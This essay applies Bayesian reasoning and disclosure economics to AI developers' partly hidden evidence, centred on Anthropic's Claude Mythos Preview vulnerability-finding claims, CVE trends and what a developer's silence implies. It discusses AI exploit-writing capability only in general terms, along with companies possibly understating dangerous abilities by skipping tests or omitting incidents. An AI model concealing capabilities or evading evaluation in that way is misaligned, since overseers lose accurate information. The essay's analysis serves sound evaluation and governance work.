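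Then on November 5 an automated Anthropic scanner, which curl had signed up for, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, rating one medium and the rest low. Stenberg found that 41 pointed to real problems, but mostly theoretical ones that no user had ever run into, and he wondered whether taking part was worth the trouble. He did not think Anthropic had officially said which model the scanner uses.

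Anthropic's tools found one flaw in curl in May, none in August and 41 problems in November. Most of the difference probably comes from how people set up the search, how long they let it run and what they counted as a vulnerability. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no flaws remain. AISLE's success shows that finding flaws at this level did not require exclusive access to Mythos Preview. It doesn't prove that AISLE's models are better than Anthropic's, since nobody has published a comparison with equal time and money.

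### November: larger totals, less clearly from one model

Anthropic's dashboard had grown considerably by November 2. The table compares its counts for flaws of all severities with those Help Net Security gave for May 22.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
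| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures cover later models of the same class and other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic does not break them down by model. The flaws counted as "valid" include some that somebody else had already reported and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside review and may include false positives. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

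By then, outsiders could at least see what kind of software had the flaws. The public entries include critical flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, and flaws rated high in the PostgreSQL database, the nginx web server and the core of Linux. The wolfSSL flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The commenter who suspected that the flaws were in abandoned toy projects was wrong about these.

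The model's severity ratings were less reliable than the overall agreement rate of 88% suggests. In the November comparison, outside firms agreed on 1,079 of the 1,128 findings that the model rated high, but on only 170 of the 302 that it rated critical. That comparison also covers only findings on Anthropic's list of disclosures. In May, Anthropic counted every high or critical rating that reviewers had assessed, and the reviewers had confirmed only 69% of the valid flaws as high or critical.

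The flood of CVEs that Schneier's commenter had found absent in April arrived later in the year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count of 100,222 for the year by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST, an association of security teams, had predicted only 66,000 for 2026, and the count passed that figure in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September*. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reported a revised projection in late September of 96,000 by the end of December, and the count passed that about six weeks later.

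VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by November 9, or about 0.5% of the year's total, according to KIberblick. The count probably misses many flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products. Even so, the total would be much the same without Anthropic's reports, so it can't be used to confirm what Anthropic said about its own model. But Bressers, who works at VulnCheck, attributes most of the year's increase in CVEs to people searching with AI. That fits Anthropic's broader warning in April that such models would soon overwhelm the people who fix software.

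Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines what kinds of flaws these were. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the results. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google cautions that this difference may largely reflect where people point their AI agents, and that CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found.

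Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, about one in 431. The number of exploited flaws still rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Patching has also caused problems. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) list November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and cite reporting that links them to hurried patches. They also note that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that month that the surge in reported flaws had peaked.

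### How the April claims have held up

Anthropic had found many real flaws that it could not show. The 629 patches are the best evidence, because they do not depend on the judgement of firms that Anthropic hired. Its claim of "thousands" of high and critical severity flaws is probably also right, but the evidence is weaker. Outside firms rated 1,411 of the findings in the November comparison high or critical. They have confirmed about 6,000 flaws of all severities, but other Claude models found some of those.

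The claimed leap in the ability to write exploits has also held up. No one has yet independently replicated Anthropic's Firefox experiment, but the UK institute's tests and the academic benchmarks also support the claim. A forecaster who heavily discounted it in April, on the grounds that companies exaggerate, would have done worse than one who mostly believed it.

The estimate of over a thousand critical flaws is still unconfirmed, and it looks too high. The firms had rated 189 findings critical in the November comparison. There may be more among the tens of thousands of candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, but the model overrates flaws most often when it rates them critical.

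The claim about every major operating system and browser is unresolved for a different reason. The dashboard covers only open-source software. Its CVE records in November included Linux, FreeBSD and a library that Firefox uses, but not Windows, macOS, Chrome or Safari. Carlini and colleagues had promised details of several flaws in closed-source software after the vendors fixed them, so it may become possible to check this claim. The size of the gain in finding flaws will also stay unresolved until somebody compares models on equal budgets.

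Outsiders could never test some of what Anthropic said in April. Carlini and colleagues wrote that engineers with no security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and woken up to a working one, and that the model had found almost all the flaws on its own after one prompt. A CVE record does not contain the prompts, and a patched flaw looks the same however many hints a person gave the model. Anthropic could publish its logs, but readers would have to trust that it had not picked the best ones.

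Nobody can check whether Anthropic needed to restrict the model either, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with it in April, when almost all the flaws it had found still lacked a patch. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 came out without a catastrophe, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at developing exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic held back.

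## How should a forecaster update on evidence described but not shown?

In April 2026 a forecaster could read what Anthropic said about Claude Mythos Preview, but not most of the flaw reports behind it. Her evidence was the announcement, so she had to base her likelihood ratio on how probable the announcement would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false.

### The announcement is the observation

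In an invented example, a developer announces that a model it has not released can break into well-defended company networks without human help, but keeps the test results private. Before the announcement, a forecaster gave this claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the developer would have a 90% chance of announcing the result if it were true, and a 15% chance if it were false, through exaggeration or an honest mistake. The likelihood ratio is 90/15, or 6, so her odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

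Suppose one of the developer's business partners then endorses the claim. Partners tend to be polite about products they received early, so she judges the endorsement only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and moves from 60% to 69%. If an outside institute had instead confirmed the claim with its own test, she might have used a ratio of 5 and moved from 60% to 88%.

The announcement changes the forecaster's probability by the same amount as the moisture meter reading changed the house buyer's. Testimony can be as strong evidence as a direct reading if false announcements are rare enough.

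Updating on a developer's announcement as if one had learned its content directly, without considering when the developer would have spoken, can give the wrong probability even if the developer never lies. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, explains why with a puzzle about three prisoners. Two of the three will die, and prisoner A does not know which, so his chance of survival is 1/3. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names B. Either A or C will therefore survive, which seems to put A's chance at 1/2, but the correct answer depends on how the jailer chooses when both B and C are going to die. A's chance is still 1/3 if the jailer tosses a coin in that case, and rises to 1/2 if he always names B.

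A forecaster can update on the truth of a statement alone, ignoring the decision to make it, only if the speaker was equally likely to make it in every situation where it is true. Developers rarely meet that condition. "Our model found serious flaws" is true whether the model found ten or ten thousand, but a developer is much more likely to hold a press event if it found ten thousand.

Outsiders often don't know how the company decides whether to make an announcement. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes formal methods for such cases, but there is a simpler option. A forecaster who finds 0.05 and 0.5 equally plausible as the chance of a false announcement can use their average, 0.275. This lowers the likelihood ratio to about 3.3 and her probability to 45%.

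A true claim can also matter less than it seems to. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* (Juchli, Taroni and Aitken, 2025) separates the credibility of a report from the relevance of the event it describes. Suppose the forecaster mainly wants to know whether AI-assisted intruders will cause a major disaster within a year. She thinks the developer's claim would be true in 80% of the cases where the disaster happens and 40% of the others. If she saw test results that proved the claim, the likelihood ratio for the disaster would be 2. With only the announcement, it is 0.75/0.45, or about 1.7. Secrecy weakens the evidence only slightly here, because most of her uncertainty is about whether the capability leads to a disaster.

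### What moves the ratio

A forecaster would naturally look for these probabilities in the developer's record. *Knowledge through social networks* compares a source to a new pregnancy test, which its makers try on women who are pregnant and women who are not, counting the positive results in each group. A developer's record is harder to use, because outsiders can't count the times the developer had a disappointing model and made no claim. They see only what share of its announcements held up. Suppose 80% did, and each claim had seemed 50% likely before the developer made it. The likelihood ratio for its announcements was then about 4, so a new claim that starts at 20% should rise to 50%, not 80%.

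A surprising claim is also evidence that its source is unreliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses a model in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose a forecaster thinks a developer is 70% likely to be reliable, and it makes a claim she had considered 20% likely. Under this model, she should raise her probability for the claim to 59% and lower her probability that the developer is reliable to 48%. If the embargo ends and the claim proves true, her probability that the developer is reliable should rise to 82%, above the initial 70%.

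People do something like this without being taught to. Collins and colleagues told some participants that a clinical nurse specialist had recommended valium for a severe cough, and others that a drug addict had. In other versions, the source recommended drinking plenty of fluids. Participants gave more weight to the reliable sources, and they trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim.

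Incentives mostly affect the chance of a false announcement. The same developer may attract customers by exaggerating what its model can do and avoid trouble by understating what could go wrong, so "our model is powerful" and "our model is safe" should get different likelihood ratios. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that AI companies play down dangers more often than they exaggerate them, and that a false warning would not benefit a company because others could soon expose it. This is an opinion unsupported by a count, and it applies only to warnings that others can check.

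An action that costs a company money is harder to fake than a statement. Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping Mythos Preview off general sale, and Mowshowitz thinks the company would have attracted far more attention by releasing it. A company that privately thought its model was ordinary would have had little reason to do this. But Anthropic may have had other motives, such as lacking the computing power to serve a large model to everyone. A costly action also shows at most that a company believes its own claim. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz gives the precedent of GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld out of general caution. He considers the concern reasonable at the time, but the model turned out to be harmless.

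A forecaster should give a precise, dated claim a higher likelihood ratio, because a developer that makes it falsely can expect to be embarrassed on that date. If this cuts the chance of a false announcement in the invented example from 0.15 to 0.05, the ratio triples to 18 and the forecaster moves to 82% instead of 60%. Most developers would call most new models "a significant advance in cyber capability", so that claim is weaker evidence. If the chance of a developer saying it is 0.9 when the forecaster's hypothesis is true and 0.6 when it is false, the ratio is 1.5 and she moves only to 27%.

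### One source counted twice

Ratios from several reports can be multiplied only if each report adds something new. Suppose three newspapers repeat the developer's announcement, and the forecaster applies a ratio of 6 to each of them. She goes from 60% to 99.7%, although she has learned nothing since the press release and should still be at 60%. Juchli and colleagues give the general rule, which for two reports is:

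*combined ratio = ratio of the first report × ratio of the second report, given the first*

A newspaper is about equally likely to copy a press release whether the release's claim is true or false, so the copied story has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for a forecaster who has already seen it. A journalist who calls two partners and asks what the model found adds more evidence.

Forecasters can easily miss that two reports share a source. In April 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball mocked people who thought Anthropic had made up Mythos when JPMorgan and many others were clearly concerned about it. Mowshowitz noted that what the bank's strategist Michael Cembalest wrote about the model drew only on public information, even though JPMorgan was taking part in Project Glasswing. Anyone who had already updated on Anthropic's announcement should therefore have given Cembalest's view little extra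 weight as evidence that the model existed and worked, though it did show that a financial professional found the public case convincing.

The outside tests of Mythos Preview raise the same problem. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the technical document published with the announcement, that an unnamed partner had seen the model complete a simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done, and fail on a simulation of industrial control equipment. The UK AI Security Institute then published its own results, in which, according to Mowshowitz, the model completed the institute's corporate simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and failed another simulation called "Cooling Tower". The two accounts match so closely that they may describe the same tests, so a forecaster should count them once until she learns otherwise.

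People are good at accounting for whether several opinions rest on the same evidence when they can see who observed what. In *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, adults judged majorities whose members had all watched the same event and majorities whose members had each watched a different one. Their answers closely resembled those of a Bayesian model that accounts for this difference. News about AI seldom makes clear who observed what, so a forecaster usually has to trace each report back to whoever ran the test.

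### Before the embargo ends

Suppose the developer in the invented example promises to publish its test results in 90 days. The forecaster gives the claim a 60% probability but says she is fairly sure the results will confirm it. She may be contradicting herself. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that merely expecting evidence should not change a belief. Her current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the results, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is.

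Say the published results would appear to confirm a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. At 60%, she should expect confirmation with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%. Confirmation would take her to 93%, and its absence to 8%. The average works out as it must:

*0.61 × 93% + 0.39 × 8% ≈ 60%*

If she thinks confirmation is 85% likely, her forecast should already be about 88%. If she waits for the embargo to end before updating, she will be holding a forecast she expects to be too low.

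The rule also prevents her from treating every outcome as support. If seeing a large number of patches by autumn would have made her more confident in Anthropic's April claims, not seeing that many should have made her less confident, by an amount that depends on how surprising that was.

It helps if the forecaster writes down both forecasts beforehand, 93% if the results confirm the claim and 8% if they do not, so that she can't later decide she had expected a disappointing result all along. She also has to say what would count as confirmation. "Were Anthropic's claims true?" has no definite answer. In April she could have asked, "By October 31, 2026, will public CVE records credit Anthropic with at least 200 flaws that the software's maintainers or an independent scorer rate high or critical?" This question names a public source, a number and a date. It also names who rates the severity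 of the flaws, which matters because the model and the maintainers often disagreed about it.

Dates need some slack, since Anthropic let some of its own deadlines pass. A question that closes on day 90 may measure the speed of the paperwork. Two separate questions are better:

- Of the findings that the developer reported in May, what share will it have published 120 days after reporting them?
- Of those it has published by then, what share will the maintainers have accepted as real?

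With separate questions about whether the developer will publish on time and what the evidence will show about the model, a forecaster can be wrong about the timing and still be right about the model. She should also decide in advance what happens if the developer publishes nothing. It is better to resolve the first question at zero and cancel only the second, because cancelling both would remove from her record the cases in which a developer failed to produce its evidence.

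Whoever writes a question about one model should name the model and state how to attribute findings to it. Anthropic's later totals combine findings from several models, so no one could have used them to score a forecast about Mythos Preview alone.

### Evidence with no release date

None of this works for evidence that the developer never promises to publish. For example, in the Mythos Preview system card, dated April 7, 2026, Anthropic discusses whether AI was already speeding up its own research.

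Anthropic combined the results of many tests into a single capability score for each model and drew a line through the scores over time. The line bent upward at Mythos Preview. Depending on where Anthropic placed the bend, scores were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. The speedup mattered because Anthropic's risk policy has a threshold for models that automate AI research, and one sign of crossing it would be AI doubling the pace of progress.

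Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the bend, and it gives four reasons on pages 43 and 44. The first comes from interviews, in which the people who made the advances behind the model said they had done so without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the piece it is "least able to substantiate publicly", since a full account would reveal sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more detail. The card also describes what outside testers found about the new model's abilities, but those tests are not evidence about who made the advances that produced it.

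Anthropic's statement that human research explained the bend should move a forecaster, but only to a limited extent. To use invented numbers again, suppose she already thought this explanation 70% likely. If it is correct, the probability that Anthropic would say so is perhaps 0.95. But Anthropic could easily have said the same in error, since it was asking researchers whether their own achievement owed much to AI, and a company has an interest in staying below its own threshold. If she gives Anthropic a 0.5 probability of making the statement when the explanation is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1.9 and she moves to 82%. No later publication is due that would move her further.

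Anthropic's other reasons are easier to assess, though outsiders can't fully check them either. The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it isn't evidence of what that model adds to research. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. In several early reports of the model making a major research contribution, the contribution turned out to be smaller than first thought. Anthropic admitted that it had checked only the positive reports, which could bias the result. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

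Some evidence about the bend is also public. Mowshowitz points out that Mythos Preview is a larger model than its predecessors, which would put it above the old trend without any help from AI researchers. He also reports that Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's public index and found that the model broke Anthropic's own trend, but mostly by catching up with OpenAI and moving narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether that comparison is meaningful.

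A forecaster can still ask about the consequences of a claim when she can't see the evidence for it. If AI had begun to speed up research at Anthropic, the company's next few models should also have scored above the old trend, so in April she could have written a question about their scores on the public index. The answer would have been only moderately informative, because more computing power or more human discoveries could produce the same scores. *Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update (2026)*, published on the same day as the system card, offers a different kind of check by asking everyone who reads the unredacted text to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

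### Should unseen evidence count for nothing?

Some people would refuse to update at all, because a company can say anything, it profits when people are impressed, and nobody can show that it is lying while the evidence is secret. In April, some of them said that Anthropic had made Mythos up.

Under Bayes' rule, ignoring an announcement means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, as if the company would be just as likely to make it if it were false. That ratio is about right for vague praise of a new product, but much too low for a claim with numbers and a disclosure deadline from a company with a reputation to lose. Even if the forecaster in the invented example thought that half of all developers in that position would make the claim falsely, she should move from 20% to 31%.

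A forecaster can go further and treat a claim as evidence for its opposite. Collins and colleagues discuss a second model that allows for this, using the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another. This position is coherent, but it requires that the company be more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Collins and colleagues also cite simulations in which such distrust splits a population into opposing camps.

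The sceptics' better argument is that if forecasters believe unsupported claims, developers will make more of them, and the claims will become less reliable. A forecaster should therefore lower the likelihood ratio she assigns to such claims as false announcements become more common. People can also withhold rewards, such as contracts or praise, until a developer shows its evidence. Neither response requires her to report a probability she does not believe.

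### Should outsiders adopt insiders' views?

The opposite position is that outsiders should believe what the developer's staff believe, since the staff have seen more. A theorem in Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, seems to support this. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people never show each other their evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

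*Aumann-agreement is common* explains informally that if an honest, rational person is more confident than the shared starting point would justify, that person must have seen evidence, and the listener can update on that fact alone. In practice the two may have to exchange estimates several times. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that they need to exchange only on the order of 100 bits to get within ten percentage points of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows.

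Real conversations don't work this way. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%. If the theorem's conditions held, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to rise, on average, to 90% once he heard hers. Few AI researchers would expect their own estimate to move a sceptical legislator that far.

The shared prior is the most doubtful condition, because people who join an AI company may have expected powerful AI before they saw any of the company's secrets. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Hanson accept that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. They suggest that most actual disagreement comes from random influences on belief and from people's prior conviction that they reason better than others. This applies to outsiders as well as insiders, so a forecaster who discounts a developer's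 staff as biased should have some reason beyond their disagreement with her.

Even a shared prior doesn't guarantee agreement. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* gives cases in which two people have the same prior and know each other's probabilities but still differ, because it is not common knowledge that they share a prior or that both update by Bayes' rule. Outsiders also rarely learn what insiders believe. They hear a company's official position instead, and usually can't reply.

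Insiders may also disagree with each other. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview for the system card. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents. One responsible officer made the official judgement that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, based on talking with staff and watching them work.

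A developer that can't show its tests can still say how many it ran and how they came out. Aumann's own example suggests that outsiders should ask for this, because it helps them judge how far to follow the developer. Two people separately toss the same coin, whose bias is unknown, and start by thinking every bias equally likely. One announces a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. That person may have seen one head in one toss, or three heads in four. If the other person has tossed once and seen a tail, they should update to 50% in the first case and 57% in the second. If the 2/3 came from 100 tosses, they should update to 66%, deferring almost completely.

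## What can be inferred when a developer says nothing?

Forecasters can apply Bayes' rule to silence as well as to announcements. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and publishes no result, the forecaster has to estimate how likely that silence would be if the result were reassuring and how likely it would be if the result were alarming. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, mostly in the case of sellers who know more than their customers about a product's quality.

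### Why silence can reveal the worst

Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is alarming and 5 is reassuring. Each can publish its score at no cost but can't fake it. Customers know that every developer has a score, and they pay more for a model they expect to be safe.

If five developers with scores from 1 to 5 all stay silent, customers assume that each has the average score, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 publish because their scores are higher than that. Customers then realise that the silent developers scored 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, which gives the developer with 3 a reason to publish. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes. Customers can then infer that the last developer scored 1, although it has published nothing.

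Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. If it worked reliably, forecasters would need no disclosure laws, because developers would reveal everything to avoid looking worse than they are.

The unravelling argument depends on an audience that rewards each improvement. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that unravelling can stop short when choices are discrete. For instance, a regulator might allow any release with an expected score of at least 2.5 and block the rest. If all five developers stay silent, the expected score is 3 and the regulator allows every release. Even the developer with a 5 then gains nothing by publishing, so its silence is not evidence of a bad result.

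### Why developers with good results may stay silent

Silence is common in real markets. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, and that many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) gave one of the two classic economic explanations for a company's silence. They assumed that disclosure is costly. A company may have to pay someone to verify the evidence, or it may lose out when competitors, customers or regulators react. If its result is only slightly better than what people would otherwise assume, publishing isn't worth the cost.

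Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) assumed instead that the company may have no evidence to show. Unravelling then fails because a company can't prove that it lacks evidence, as Jiang explains in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019). To outsiders, a developer that hides an alarming result looks the same as one that never ran the test, or one that ran it under an agreement that forbids publication.

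In October 2026 Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combined the two explanations. In their model, each company has a result *x* and a cost of disclosure *c*, and outsiders see neither unless the company discloses. The value of silence, *v*, is the result that outsiders should expect from a company that says nothing. A company discloses only if its result minus the cost is at least as good as *v*, so *v* has to satisfy this condition:

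*v = expected value of x, given that x < v + c*

When a company says nothing, outsiders should estimate its result as the average among companies for which disclosure was not worth its cost, *c*. If *c* is always zero, the result is unravelling. If *c* is fixed and positive, this is the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If *c* is zero for some companies and infinite for the rest, it is the model of Dye, Jung and Kwon, since an infinite cost keeps a company silent just as having nothing to show would.

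Suppose that results run from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring), with every value equally likely, and that disclosure has a fixed cost of 0.1 on the same scale. If *v* is the average result among silent companies, those with results below *v* + 0.1 stay silent. Their average is half of that threshold, so *v* = (*v* + 0.1)/2, which gives *v* = 0.1. Every company with a result below 0.2 is therefore silent. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer implies the worst result. If the cost rises to 0.3, every company below 0.6 is silent, including some with better results than average.

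### How much cover an embargo gives

An embargo or an NDA effectively makes disclosure impossible. On the same scale from 0 to 1, suppose that a developer is unable to disclose its result with probability *q*, whatever the result is, and can otherwise disclose it without penalty.

Developers that can't disclose have an average result of 1/2. Those that can will stay silent only if their result is below *v*. This happens with probability *v*, and their average result is *v*/2. The value of silence is the average over both groups, weighted by how often each is silent:

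*v = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × v × v/2] / [q + (1 − q) × v]*

Multiplying out gives *(1 − q)v² + 2qv − q = 0*, and the positive solution is:

*v = √q / (1 + √q)*

The total probability of silence is √*q*. If a forecaster counts any result below 0.2 as dangerous, her probability of a dangerous result is 20% before she knows whether the developer will publish. The table also shows what that probability should be if the developer stays silent.

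| Chance that the developer can't disclose (*q*) | Value of silence | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent developer has a dangerous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 32% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 95% | 21% |

A developer's silence has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of danger when few developers are under embargo, but only 1.07 when nine in ten are, in which case the forecaster should hardly change their estimate.

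A real embargo therefore also protects developers that are free to publish. A developer with a result of 0.3 and no embargo will publish it if *q* is 0.1, because outsiders would otherwise assume 0.24. If *q* is 0.9, it can stay silent because outsiders will assume 0.49. Of the developers that could publish, 24% withhold their results when *q* is 0.1 and 49% when *q* is 0.9.

The first case also shows why a company might volunteer bad news. A result of 0.3 is well below average, but publishing it is better than letting people assume something worse. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to a sample of earnings forecasts by company managers, which included many negative surprises. They estimated that the cost of disclosure was high on average and varied widely. AI developers also admit failures, as Anthropic did in August when it raised its estimate of its models' past biological risk.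 A forecaster who sees such an admission should not rule out that the developer is withholding something worse.

Outsiders have to estimate *q*, and developers have a reason to make it look high. It helps to check exactly what an agreement forbids. For instance, the NDA in OpenAI's biology programme allows OpenAI to announce whether anyone won the prize. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that someone broke all the safeguards in a programme like this, and the company says nothing after it ends. If she thinks silence is 90% likely after a successful attack and 60% likely otherwise, since companies often don't report that nothing happened, she should raise her estimate to 39%.

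The evidential value of silence should also change when an embargo ends. If *q* then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the developer still publishes nothing, the forecaster should lower her estimate from 0.49 to 0.24. But if developers often publish late because of a backlog, as Anthropic did with some of its software flaws, *q* might fall only to 0.5, in which case her estimate should fall only to 0.41.

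Outsiders can infer more from a developer's silence if they know that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers outside evaluators working inside a developer, describes an agreement that would let the developer block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. The developer could then no longer pretend that there was nothing to publish. This only works if people notice that the findings are missing, and the paper warns that treating participation itself as a sign of good practice could create a false sense of security.

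A visible redaction has a similar effect, because readers know that the developer removed something. Anthropic left a whole incident out of its August report, which was harder to interpret because readers of the report alone could not tell that anything was missing.

A developer can also avoid having anything to disclose. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in which sellers choose not to test their products because buyers would later demand the results. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) discusses models in which outsiders can't observe which test the sender chose, so silence may reflect that choice as well as a bad result. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says an AI company could understate dangerous abilities by not running relevant tests or not reporting key results. In the example above, *q* was a matter of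 luck, but if developers skip tests they expect to fail, having no results is itself a bad sign.

### Good news for investors, bad news for regulators

Unlike in the cases so far, a developer's audiences may want different results. The ability to break into computer networks, for example, may impress investors but alarm regulators. A developer then has reasons both to publish its result and to hide it, whether the result is strong or weak.

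*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes a simpler case, in which a buyer can reveal how much she values a product before the seller names a price. A buyer who would pay a lot prefers not to say so. When people don't always gain by revealing what they know, the outcome can be anything from full disclosure to none.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 20% probability that an unreleased model is dangerously good at hacking. The developer has tested the model but publishes nothing.

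- If the developer mainly wants to impress investors, she expects silence 30% of the time if the model is dangerous and 80% of the time if it isn't. She should move down to about 9%.
- If it mainly wants to avoid regulation, she expects silence 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 30% of the time if it isn't. She should move up to 40%.
- If she finds the two motives equally likely, silence has a probability of 55% either way, and she should stay at 20%.

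Two forecasters who disagree only about why a developer is silent can therefore revise their risk estimates in opposite directions. They would do better to argue about the developer's motive than about the model, since they already agree about the model.

Developers can also switch abruptly from publishing to silence as the regulatory penalty for publishing rises. Suppose investors value a model at its capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, but publishing a result costs the developer a fixed share of that value because regulators put tighter limits on more capable models. If the share is 40%, the developer with the best model keeps 0.6 by publishing. That beats the 0.5 investors would assume if everyone were silent, so it publishes, and the others follow in turn as before. If the share is 60%, the best developer would keep only 0.4, and every developer is better off if all stay silent.

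Bertomeu and colleagues show that a cost of this kind makes disclosure equivalent to Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which owners of good used cars won't sell at the average price. Full disclosure is still possible at 60% if investors assume the worst about any silent developer. But Bertomeu and colleagues argue that a market is more likely to settle on silence, since developers could credibly explain why they all prefer it. If so, a fairly small change in expected regulation could make a whole industry stop publishing, and one company's silence would then be no evidence about its model.

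One open question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is whether companies would tell a government that their own systems looked dangerous. They could hesitate because rivals, as well as regulators, may react to a warning.

Forecasters can learn more from a developer's silence when its audiences all want the same result. Investors, customers and regulators all prefer a model whose safeguards are hard to break, so a developer that tested its safeguards and won't say even roughly how often they worked probably did not do well. Security is a weaker reason to withhold a rough figure than to withhold the details of an attack, since the figure is of little use to attackers.

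A developer that can show investors its results confidentially has less need to impress them in public, so its public silence is weaker evidence that the model is ordinary. A change in what a developer publishes is also informative. Suppose a developer has published results from the same hacking test for its last four models and omits them for the fifth. Its audiences are probably much the same as before, so the result is a more likely reason for the omission than a change in audience. The test may also have become too easy to be useful, but the developer would lose nothing by saying so.

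### What people infer in practice

These calculations assume that people draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin and colleagues tested this on 324 people, most of them undergraduates, who played a game for 45 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever a sender is silent.

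Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time, but a 2 only about 45% of the time. In the group that kept the same roles and got no feedback, the hidden numbers averaged 1.73, while receivers' guesses averaged 2.24. Senders predicted those guesses almost exactly, so they knew they would gain by hiding a 2.

The receivers were too trusting, and their guesses after a silence were 0.51 too high on average. But guessing 1 every time, as the theory prescribes, would have been 0.73 too low on average. A forecaster who assumes the worst about every silent developer will also be too pessimistic, unless nearly all developers with better news disclose what they can.

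Jin and colleagues found that telling players the true number after every round made receivers' guesses after silence more accurate. In a group that got this feedback and switched roles at random, those guesses averaged 1.50 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.46. A group that switched roles without feedback still guessed 2.09 on average, against a true average of 1.67. Raising the payments tenfold for one further guess did not make receivers more careful, and they lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Statistics on how often senders had reported each number did not help either.

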